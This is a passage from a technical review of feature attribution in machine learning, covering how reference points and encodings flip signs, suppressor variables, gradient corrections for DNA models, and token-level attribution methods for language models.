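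There is no general rule for choosing the reference point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that a weather system has no obvious "null" state and that its average state may never occur. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference by the model's predicted probabilities rather than picking an input by rule of thumb. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) gives more weight to references that suit the input, and notes that no rigorous theory defines the best reference for arbitrary inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the path from reference to input but still describes the reference as typically a black image.

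### Re-encoding the input and changing the reference

To run the shift test on any network, one can add a layer in front that subtracts $m$, then feed it inputs with $m$ added. For an image network that pads its edges with zeros, this is safer than editing the biases, because a single correction to each bias would be wrong near the edges. The outputs and raw gradients should match the originals up to rounding. If they don't, the set-up contains a mistake and the scores can't be compared.

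Testing both a uniform shift and one that differs between features is useful, since the black reference passed the first and failed the second. Any sign that changes while the outputs stay the same comes from the encoding and should be discounted. Recalculating the scores with a reference that moves with the data fixes the problem.

Gradient times input doesn't need a second run, because its new score is the old one plus $m_i$ times the gradient. A large enough shift can reverse the sign of the score for any feature with a nonzero gradient, so the test is most informative with encodings that people use in practice, such as 0 to 1, −1 to 1 and values with the average subtracted.

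The next step is to keep the encoding fixed and repeat the calculation with several references that someone might want to compare the input with. A sign that changes between references isn't necessarily an error, as the temperature maps show, but it can't be interpreted without its reference. "Negative compared with the average patient, positive compared with a healthy one" is a usable result. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) include the reference among the choices that every study should report, because they hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

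Taking absolute values too early hides any sign changes between references. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) sensibly repeats integrated gradients on recordings of brain activity with an all-zero and a noise reference, but it averages absolute scores, so its results can't show whether any signs changed. Signs can also be unreliable if the gradients are computed at too few points on the line between the reference and the input, because a weak negative score could then be just numerical error. *Visualizing the Impact* recommends checking completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the reference, and adding points if the sum is far off.

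A feature can be uninformative even if its score keeps the same sign through all these changes, such as a watermark that appears equally often on pictures of horses and dogs. If the reference point shifts with the data, the watermark's scores keep their signs in every encoding and describe the model correctly, but we need labelled pictures to find out whether the watermark is related to the right answer.

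## Features the model uses that carry no information about the answer

A suppressor variable has no association with the correct answer, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature and so become more accurate. Suppressors often get negative scores, and they are the strongest reason to treat a negative score as a sign of irrelevance.

### Subtracting the noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start with a classifier that has only two features. The correct answer $z$ is either +1 or −1. The first feature is the answer plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone:

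$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Two microphones would produce data like this if one picked up a voice and the hum of a fan, and the other picked up only the fan. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about $z$. But subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ leaves $z$, so the model $f = x_1 - x_2$, with weights (1, −1), is never wrong.

In a linear model the raw gradient is the weight, so $x_2$ has a gradient of −1. The feature carries no information about the answer, but the model depends on it, so the minus sign does not mean that $x_2$ is irrelevant to the model.

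Only the raw gradient reliably gives $x_2$ a negative score here. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the features are 1.5 and 0.5, and gradient times input gives 1.5 and −0.5. If $\eta = -0.5$, the features are 0.5 and −0.5, and both scores are +0.5. Integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a negative score when $x_2$ is above its reference value and a positive score when it is below.

Noise rarely matches this exactly. In the general version of the example, each feature has its own Gaussian noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$ between them. The answer still affects only $x_1$. The most accurate classifier possible predicts +1 whenever $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ is positive, with

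$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\, s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ only scales the weights so that their squares add up to one. The ratio between them is what matters. Given $x_2$, the best estimate of the noise in $x_1$ is $(c\, s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and the classifier subtracts it. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the results are:

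| Noise correlation $c$ | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.71 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 87% |
| −0.8 | 0.70 | +0.71 | 97% |

In all three rows, $x_2$ has the same distribution whether the answer is +1 or −1, so on its own it carries no information about the answer. It is still useful to the model in the top and bottom rows, and equally so in both. Its weight has the opposite sign to the noise correlation.

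A suppressor with a positive weight is easy to construct even without random mismatches. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the answer and $x_2$ is independent of it. The best model adds the two features, so both have a weight of +1. A suppressor can also rank first. With $c = -0.8$ and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is about +0.90, more than twice that of the only informative feature.

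The choice of reference point can also remove the minus sign. Morasso and colleagues recommend using the nearest point on the decision boundary. With that reference, the suppressor in the first row of the table would get about half of the total score, and its score would be positive for every input that the model assigns to class +1.

A negative weight also doesn't show that a feature is a suppressor, because an informative feature that is negatively associated with the answer can have one too. For example, a feature that equals $-z$ plus its own noise would have a negative weight because its low values are evidence for +1.

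### Covariance in place of weights

In 2014 Haufe and others proposed a way of interpreting linear models of brain activity that does identify the suppressor. The pattern method replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, calculated over a dataset. For a linear model, this is the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weights. For $x_2$ it is

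$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \alpha\, c\, s_1 s_2 - \alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}\, s_2^2 = 0$$

The first term comes from the noise that $x_2$ shares with $x_1$, and the second comes from the model's subtraction of $x_2$. The two terms cancel for every value of $c$. As a model removes more of the noise, its output correlates less with the feature that measures the noise.

Removal tests give a different result. Wilming and colleagues modelled removal by setting a feature's weight to zero and measuring how much the squared difference between output and answer grew. They also calculated permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the examples. With $c = 0.8$ and the same variances as before, their formulas for the removal tests and the covariances of the full data give:

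| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, or raw gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after removal | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 1.91 | 0.51 |

Changing $c$ to −0.8 reverses the sign of the suppressor's weight and leaves every other number in this table the same. Removal tests have other problems, but here they correctly show that the model gets worse without $x_2$. They can't show whether the model needed $x_2$ as evidence about the answer or to remove noise from another feature.

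SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (which look for the nearest input with a different prediction) also gave the suppressor a nonzero score. All the methods that gave it zero used correlations in the training data. They include PatternAttribution, which passed every input-shift test on digits.

The pattern method has the opposite problem. Suppose a third feature also contained $z$, with independent noise, and the model gave it a weight of zero. Its covariance with the output would still be positive, so the method would give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. A pattern therefore shows which features vary with the model's output, whether or not the model uses them.

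*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested many of these methods on artificial images of 64 pixels. The answer changed the pixels in the upper and lower left, while an unrelated distractor changed those in the upper left and upper right. A good linear classifier therefore had to use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. Across 100 datasets, the pattern method separated informative from uninformative pixels almost perfectly when the signal was strong. LIME and the permutation methods scored only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing.

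In one dataset, some methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal. The benchmark took the absolute value of every score, so its results show that methods highlight suppressors, but not whether the suppressors' scores were positive or negative.

### Two meanings of importance

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the answer. They call this the statistical association property. It is a minimum requirement, since even a watermark is associated with the answer if it happens to be more common on horse pictures.

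One objection to marking these features as important is that people can draw the wrong conclusions from the explanation. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will subtract the part of blood pressure that age accounts for, so age will get a negative weight. A doctor might conclude that old age protects against the disease, or reject a good model because it relies on something medically irrelevant. A researcher looking for new risk factors would waste time on age. A suppressor, as a feature like age is called here, also wouldn't help anyone looking for a treatment, because changing it can't change the disease.

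Sensitive attributes raise the same problem. If interviewers give one group higher marks regardless of ability, a hiring model could use group membership to subtract the bias from the marks. A nonzero weight on group membership would make the model fairer, but an auditor who saw only the weight might conclude that the model discriminates.

The opposing view is that an explanation should show what the model uses. Wilming and colleagues note that most saliency methods are meant to do this, whether or not their developers say so. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom based on the same idea along with integrated gradients. It requires a feature to get a nonzero score if an input and its reference point differ only in that feature and the model's outputs for them differ.

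No method can satisfy both the axiom and the statistical association property when a model uses a suppressor. For example, $f = x_1 - x_2$ outputs 1 for the input (1.5, 0.5) and −0.5 for the reference point (1.5, 2), which differ only in $x_2$. The axiom therefore requires a nonzero score for $x_2$, while the statistical association property requires zero.

The example also shows why someone might want to know about the suppressor. If the second microphone broke and always returned 2, the model would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. An explanation that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would hide this weakness. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for instance to remove the rest from the data.

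People who disagree about whether a model uses a feature may have different changes to the input in mind. One example is a model that outputs $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two microphone recordings. Turning up a fan that raises both recordings by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so in this sense the model does not use the noise. Unplugging the second microphone changes only $x_2$, so the output changes. Gradients describe the second kind of change, where one feature changes and the others stay fixed.

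Haufe and colleagues accept that different needs call for different kinds of explanation, but they make the stronger claim that the purposes people usually have in mind all require a statistical association. This is convincing for scientific discovery and choosing treatments, which concern the world outside the model, but less so for testing how a model will behave when a sensor fails, where leaving out a suppressor would be a serious omission.

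### A large breakfast and a low diabetes risk

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which the minus sign is easy to misread. A patient who may have diabetes eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population, 15% of patients have diabetes, and $C$ averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes.

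A reading of 125 by itself implies a diabetes risk of about 7%. If the patient ate only 20 units of carbohydrate, the risk is about 96%, because the breakfast can't account for such a high reading. With 60 units it is about 3%. In the best possible model, the logit falls by 0.16 for every extra unit of carbohydrate, so breakfast has a negative gradient. Ordinary Shapley values also link a large breakfast to a lower risk. This is because a large breakfast makes a high reading weaker evidence of diabetes, not because it prevents the disease.

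Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Once we know a collider's value, learning about one cause changes what we should believe about the other. Breakfast, the suppressor, is therefore associated with diabetes, the answer, only when we know the glucose reading.

The paper's method, cc-Shapley, modifies ordinary Shapley values by treating the other features as if someone had set them by hand rather than observed them. A glucose level set by hand would carry no information about what the patient ate or whether they have diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of exactly zero. The benefit of knowing about breakfast is credited to glucose, because that knowledge makes the glucose reading more informative.

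In a second simulated example, the features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and BMI on its own is positively associated with the disease. But its ordinary Shapley values are negative, because a high BMI provides another explanation for high glucose and blood sugar. BMI therefore gets negative scores even though it is informative. With cc-Shapley, the sign becomes positive again.

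Martin and Haufe point out that negative relevance doesn't by itself identify a suppressor, since some features do lower the target. To tell the cases apart, their method requires a diagram of which variables cause which others, and researchers rarely have a complete one. The method is also slow for large inputs because of the number of feature combinations. It assumes that each variable has a fixed meaning, which a pixel doesn't, so it can't be used directly on ordinary photographs.

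### Correcting the scores of nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model, the sign of a suppressor's gradient can change from one input to the next. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct such a case from two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The answer is +1 if the signals have the same sign and −1 otherwise. A perfect classifier can use the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which removes the disturbance and multiplies the two signals. The slope of this product with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is

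$$x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3 = s_1 - s_2$$

The slope is −1 with signals of 1 and 2 but +1 with signals of 2 and 1, although the answer is +1 and the disturbance has the same role in both cases. A map would therefore show the suppressor as negative for the first input and positive for the second.

Gjølbye and colleagues' PatternLocal applies the pattern method around one input at a time. It first fits a simple linear model to the classifier near that input, as LIME does. It then takes training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output. Gjølbye and colleagues use this output instead of the correct answer because using the answer would explain the task rather than the model.

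The suppressor gets a score of zero in this example, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so the result depends on the neighbourhood being wide. In a very small round neighbourhood, the features would be almost uncorrelated and have nearly equal variances. The scores would then be proportional to the linear model's weights again, and the suppressor would get a nonzero score.

On artificial images of block shapes against noisy backgrounds, PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other explanation methods in the nonlinear tasks. When the shapes moved and rotated and the background noise was correlated, simple edge detectors, which don't use the model, did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method using the known locations of the shapes, which nobody has in practice. PatternLocal also needs many training examples similar to the input, and works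 best when the images line up, as many medical scans do.

Another approach is to reduce or remove correlations between features before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five transformations designed to do this, combined with 16 explanation methods. Most of them are whitening transformations, which also give every feature the same variance.

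In the two-feature Gaussian model, only one of the five transformations, partial regression, gave the suppressor a weight of zero. It replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict. On images of block shapes with correlated backgrounds, partial regression was among the least effective, while three of the others brought the explanations close to the quality they had with uncorrelated backgrounds. Clark and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the larger number of features in the images, since partial regression doesn't fully remove correlations when there are many features.

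After partial regression, the second transformed feature gets a score of zero because the classifier no longer needs it. The transformation replaces $x_1$ with $x_1 - (c\,s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, which is the noise subtraction that the classifier would otherwise have learned. The system as a whole still responds to the original $x_2$ in the same way, so anyone who wants to know what happens if the second microphone fails should calculate the gradient with respect to the original measurements.

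### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The methods above assume that a score mostly reflects the model, and that the difficulty is in separating evidence from noise removal. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, question this assumption with an experiment on 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to some of the pictures and trained convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, in three settings:

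- With the confounded data, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was evidence for "dog".
- With the balanced data, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the answer but could hide parts of the animal.
- With the unmarked data, no training picture had it.

They then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The scores below are the percentage chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, a measure called AUROC:

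| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Unmarked | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark as evidence, since their score dropped from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark stopped being informative. The networks trained on balanced data scored about the same whether or not it was informative. If saliency maps reflected what the networks had learned about the watermark, the two groups' maps should have looked quite different.

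Clark and colleagues measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. It was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, whichever way the network had been trained. They then calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained:

| Method | Watermark present or absent | All three training settings | Confounded or balanced training |
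|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 15% | 3% |

The watermark scored highest in networks that had never seen one during training, so they could not have learned to use it as evidence or as a suppressor. An edge detector, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflected how much the watermark stood out.

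A second experiment inverted the brightness encoding, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures looked the same, and the newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now assigned less importance to the watermarked area when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained on confounded or balanced data, while deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still assigned more importance to the area when the watermark was present.

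A reference point of zero, a common default, would explain much of this. Under the new encoding, zero represents white instead of black, as in the input shift on digits, so the reference is closer to a bright watermark. Changing the reference along with the encoding might remove the effect.

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before averaging, so their watermark analysis measures importance but not sign. A watermark that strongly favours "dog" could have the same ratio as one whose positive and negative pixels cancel. A signed version could use integrated gradients with each picture's unmarked copy as the reference point, as in the horse-picture example. The watermark's total score should then differ between the confounded and balanced networks.

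The experiment also used a single type of network with default settings, and it didn't control how much information the animals carried. Still, the scores barely differed between networks that used the watermark as evidence and networks for which it carried no information about the answer. A bright watermark on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a shortcut.

### Testing the feature against the answer

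The scores don't show whether a feature is informative, so we have to test it in labelled data. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) distinguish two tests in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. The first checks whether the feature on its own is associated with the answer, and the second whether it still helps to predict the answer when we already know all the other features.

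| Associated alone | Associated given the other features | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The feature is informative and adds something that the others lack |
| yes | no | The feature is informative but redundant |
| no | yes | The feature is a suppressor, or matters only in combination with others |
| no | no | There is no evidence that the feature is informative |

A correlation or a comparison of averages is often enough for the first test, although a curved relationship needs a more flexible measure. For the second, one can train a model with the feature and another without it, then compare their errors on new data. In the Gaussian example, $x_2$ has no correlation with the answer, but adding it to $x_1$ raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%. Shuffling the feature's values in an existing model is quicker, but it tests whether that model relies on the feature, and a poorly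 trained model may rely on a feature it doesn't need.

Weichwald and colleagues applied both tests to recordings of brain activity from people told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Some rhythms in higher brain areas differed between the two instructions but added no information about which instruction was given once the other rhythms were known. These areas therefore seemed to respond to the instruction only through other parts of the brain. A model could leave their rhythms unused, so a low score would not mean that those rhythms were unrelated to the task.

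A negative score is easier to interpret if we compare the direction of the association in the two tests. On its own, breakfast has no association with diabetes, but it has a negative one once we know the glucose reading, so its negative score reflects a correction to that reading. BMI has a positive association on its own and a negative one given glucose and blood sugar. If the association is negative in both tests, the score is more likely to mean that higher values of the feature are evidence against the answer.

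These tests alone can't resolve the third row of the table. Martin and Haufe warn that some features matter only in combination. If two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the answer is their product, neither is associated with the answer on its own, but together they determine it. It would be wrong to call them uninformative, and deciding whether a feature like this is a suppressor requires some knowledge of how the data were generated.

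For photographs, testing a recognisable feature is usually more useful than testing single pixels, because the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next. To test a watermark, one can count how often it appears in each class. If it appears in 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, it is informative, but if it appears in 50% of both, it is not informative on its own. The count has to come from data like those the model will be used on.

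## Negative scores on letters, words and tokens

Models receive letters and words as numbers, so the gradient for each one exists and has a sign. But the gradient describes a tiny change that no real letter or word can undergo. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but an A in a DNA sequence can't become slightly more like a C. Two models that agree on every real input can therefore give the same letter gradients with opposite signs.

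### Four gradients for one DNA letter

Most models of DNA represent each position in a sequence with four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. The letter at that position gets a 1 and the other three get 0, so an A is (1, 0, 0, 0). This is called one-hot encoding, and in any valid sequence the four numbers at each position add up to 1.

Take a trained model $f$ and add a term for one position:

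$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + k\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. But all four gradients at that position change by $k$. With $k = -1$, a position that contains an A might look like this:

| Gradient for | A (present) | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
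| New model | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Either model, after subtracting its mean | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Gradient times input gives a nonzero score only to the letter present, because the inputs for the other three are 0. The A's score therefore changes from +0.6 to −0.4, although no experiment on real sequences could distinguish the two models.

The extra term resembles the function that Srinivas and Fleuret added to every logit. Every training sequence satisfies the same constraint, so training does little to control how the model behaves on inputs that violate it. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) found that networks with larger random starting weights had larger stray gradients of this kind after training.

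The constant $k$ cancels when we compare letters. Replacing the A with a C changes the first number from 1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1, so the predicted effect is $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ in the original model and $-0.8 - (-0.4) = -0.4$ in the new one. The correction that Majdandzic and colleagues propose uses this fact. At each position they subtract the mean $\mu$ of the four gradients, which removes the part of the gradient that points away from the valid inputs. For the A, this gives

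$$G_A - \mu = \frac{(G_A - G_C) + (G_A - G_G) + (G_A - G_T)}{4}$$

The corrected score for A is three quarters of the average predicted loss from replacing A with another letter. A negative score now means that, by linear extrapolation, the average alternative would do better than A. The four corrected scores at each position add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all four are zero.

To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues used 20,000 artificial sequences from an earlier study, each 200 letters long and containing known motifs, which are short patterns that proteins bind to. They trained each network design 50 times. The correction consistently brought maps from raw gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and expected gradients closer to the known motifs, an improvement they call substantial. Real data had no known answer, so they compared maps with the average map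 of 50 networks instead. Positions with larger stray gradients again improved more.

They also measured the angle between the gradient and the flat surface on which valid inputs lie. In each map, the angle was above 30° at about 20–40% of positions and above 60° at about 5–15%. Above 60°, the four raw gradients at a position must all have the same sign, so the correction flips the sign of at least one unless they are all equal. That gradient may belong to a letter that isn't present, in which case gradient times input would not show the change.

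Many of the large angles occurred where the scores were small, and the correction does not remove other sources of noise. But it takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse, so Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying it. The same correction works for proteins, with 20 amino acids in place of four letters.

### From thousands of slopes to one score

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replace each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The gradient for a token is a list of the same length. To colour a word in a heatmap, we reduce the gradient to a single score, and how we do this determines whether the score can be negative.

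Suppose a token has the two-number embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 3). There are three common ways to summarise it:

| Summary | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the embedding | $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times 3$ | −2 |
| Norm (L2) | $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 3^2}$ | 3.04 |
| Mean | $(0.5 + 3)/2$ | +1.75 |

The dot product is gradient times input, summed over the embedding. Its sign is relative to a vector of zeros, which normally doesn't represent any word. The −2 means that replacing the embedding with zeros would raise the output by about 2. The mean of the gradient also has a sign, but it describes the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any sensible change in a text.

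The gradient's norm measures how fast the output changes in the steepest direction, so it can't be negative. Discarding the sign is more defensible for an embedding than for a pixel, because a pixel can only move up or down, while an embedding can move in countless directions. Whenever the gradient isn't zero, half of those directions raise the output and half lower it. The sign therefore has meaning only after we choose a direction, and the natural choice is toward the embedding of another real word.

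The choice of replacement token can reverse the sign. Replacing the token above with one whose embedding is (1, −1.5) changes the output by $-1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 3 = -2$, so the original token looks like supporting evidence. Replacing it with a token at (2, 0) changes the output by +3, so the original token looks like opposing evidence. The dot product of −2 also suggests opposing evidence, so it agrees only with the second comparison.

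### Planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the summary matters, using an experiment with known answers. The researchers added artificial tokens to film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "label 0" and another meant "label 1". In the others, a token counted only if a second one was also present, or the order of two tokens decided the label.

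They trained two kinds of classifier, BERT (a widely used language model of the time) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text in sequence), on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts. On texts with a planted shortcut, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original texts were 50% accurate, no better than chance. The first group must therefore have relied on the planted tokens.

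For each method, Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the one or two top-scored tokens that were planted ones. The ranges cover nine combinations of dataset and shortcut:

| Summary of the gradient | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Dot product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |

For BERT, the unsigned norm was far better than the dot product. On short film reviews with a single planted token that determined the answer, the dot product had a precision of 0.29, so it ranked some other token above the planted one in 71% of the reviews. For the LSTM, the dot product beat the norm in seven of the nine combinations. Neither summary is right in general. Bastings and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models differ because certain connections in BERT make its gradients less noisy. All the results come from a single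 training run.

The dot product ranks tokens from most positive to most negative, so it would put a decisive token with a large negative score last. Low precision doesn't prove that this happened, because a small positive score would also put a token low in the ranking. But one of the paper's examples, from a BERT classifier of film reviews, shows that it can happen. The token "eastwood" had the highest score under the norm and the lowest under both the dot product and LIME. Someone checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have concluded from the norm that it did, or from the other two methods that the name counted against the prediction.

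Integrated gradients worked better with a reference more word-like than zeros, consistent with the general dependence on the reference point. For BERT on the short reviews, its precision was 0.29 with an all-zero reference, the same as the dot product's, and 0.71 with BERT's "mask" token as the reference.

### Deleting the lowest-scored words

If a low or negative score marked a word as irrelevant, deleting such words should leave the meaningful part of a text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this with the signed dot product in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted a low-scored word and recalculated the scores, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Words with clearly negative scores were among the first deleted.

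In one case, the model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When the process had reduced the question to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, about 2.3 words of a question remained in this task and in one about photographs, and 1.5 words remained in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

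People struggled to understand the reduced text. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had got right. With the reduced text, human scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the reading questions and from 76.1 to 40.6 on the questions about photographs. When the workers chose between the reduced text and text with randomly deleted words, they split almost evenly.

The scores may have described the model correctly. Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and "Broncos" had the lowest score, though it was the word a reader would most expect to matter. Without it, no reader could know which team the question was about, but removing it hardly changed the model's answer or confidence. Feng and colleagues regard this as a failure of the model, since the score correctly showed that the model relied little on the name.

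Low scores were also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. These scores came from removing each word in turn, not from gradients. A score describes a word's role in the current sentence and may not hold once the sentence changes.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same, but the average number of words the reading model needed rose from 2.3 to 5.0. Much of the strange behavior therefore came from overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data.

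### Attribution for large language models

Large language models generate one token at a time, so each generated token has its own map of scores over all the tokens before it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 handle this case, and most are designed to remove the sign from the scores.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each token with a norm, which measures how far a small change of fixed size in the token's embedding could move some property of the prediction. One version measures the effect on the logit of a chosen word. It traced a model's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, but the score can't show whether "Columbia" made "liberal" more or less likely than another university would have. A second version measures the effect on the whole distribution of possible next words. A sign would make no sense there, because the measure of change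 is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Two of the three versions did better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 removal tests, which is evidence about which tokens matter but not about the direction of their effects.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM, a method that works much like Grad-CAM. In each layer, it combines the gradient with the information that the model's attention mechanism collects from each token, and it sets negative totals to zero before combining the layers. A token with contributions of +3 in one layer and −5 in another would therefore count as +3. The final map has no negative scores, and a positive score doesn't guarantee that the token helped overall.

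Huang and Chan's test of attribution methods also requires scores between 0 and 1, because it keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Testing a signed method this way means first converting its negative scores into probabilities. Clamping them to zero would treat opposing evidence as irrelevant, while taking absolute values would treat it as support.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to give each token a nonnegative score. The method adds a measure of how sharply the output curves to a measure of how much the prediction changes when a mask replaces the token, then multiplies the sum by a weight based on attention. None of these three quantities can be negative. Suppose the model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.5. If masking one token raises this to 0.7 and masking another lowers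 it to 0.3, HETA's measure of change is 0.087 for both, although the first token opposes the answer and the second supports it.

Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for HETA on a test that subtracts the score on an irrelevant passage from the score on the relevant one. As they define the test, nonnegative scores that add up to 1 can't give a result above 1, but HETA's published results are between 4.25 and 5.10. They must have also scaled the measure in some other way, which makes the size of HETA's advantage hard to judge.

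*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) is the exception because it keeps the sign. It multiplies a modified gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the embedding of a space. A negative score means that replacing the token with a space is predicted to raise the output. This comparison is easier to interpret than one with zeros because a space is a real token.

GIM modifies the gradient because of how attention divides its weight among tokens. The weights add up to one, so if two tokens carry the same information and one loses weight, the other gains it and the output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this self-repair. If token $j$ has weight $s_j$ and its information would contribute $c_j$ to the output at full weight, the gradient of the output with respect to the token's attention score is

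$$s_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k\Big)$$

When two tokens both contribute 1 and have equal weights, the bracket is zero for each, and both look unimportant. If the contributions are instead 1 and 0.8, their average is 0.9, and the gradients are +0.05 and −0.05. The second token also supports the output, but this part of its gradient is negative because more attention to it would take attention away from the first token, which contributes more. The same arithmetic makes a class's log-probability fall when a rival's logit rises faster.

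To reduce the cancellation, GIM spreads the attention weights more evenly during the backward pass. It also makes two other adjustments. In tests on seven language models, it usually found influential tokens better than ordinary gradient times input. The closest test of negative tokens removes the lowest-scored tokens first. For one model, Gemma-2 2B, on a fact-checking task, this raised the output by about 1% on average. Removing opposing evidence should raise the output, but the effect is tiny and the test mixes negative scores with scores near zero.

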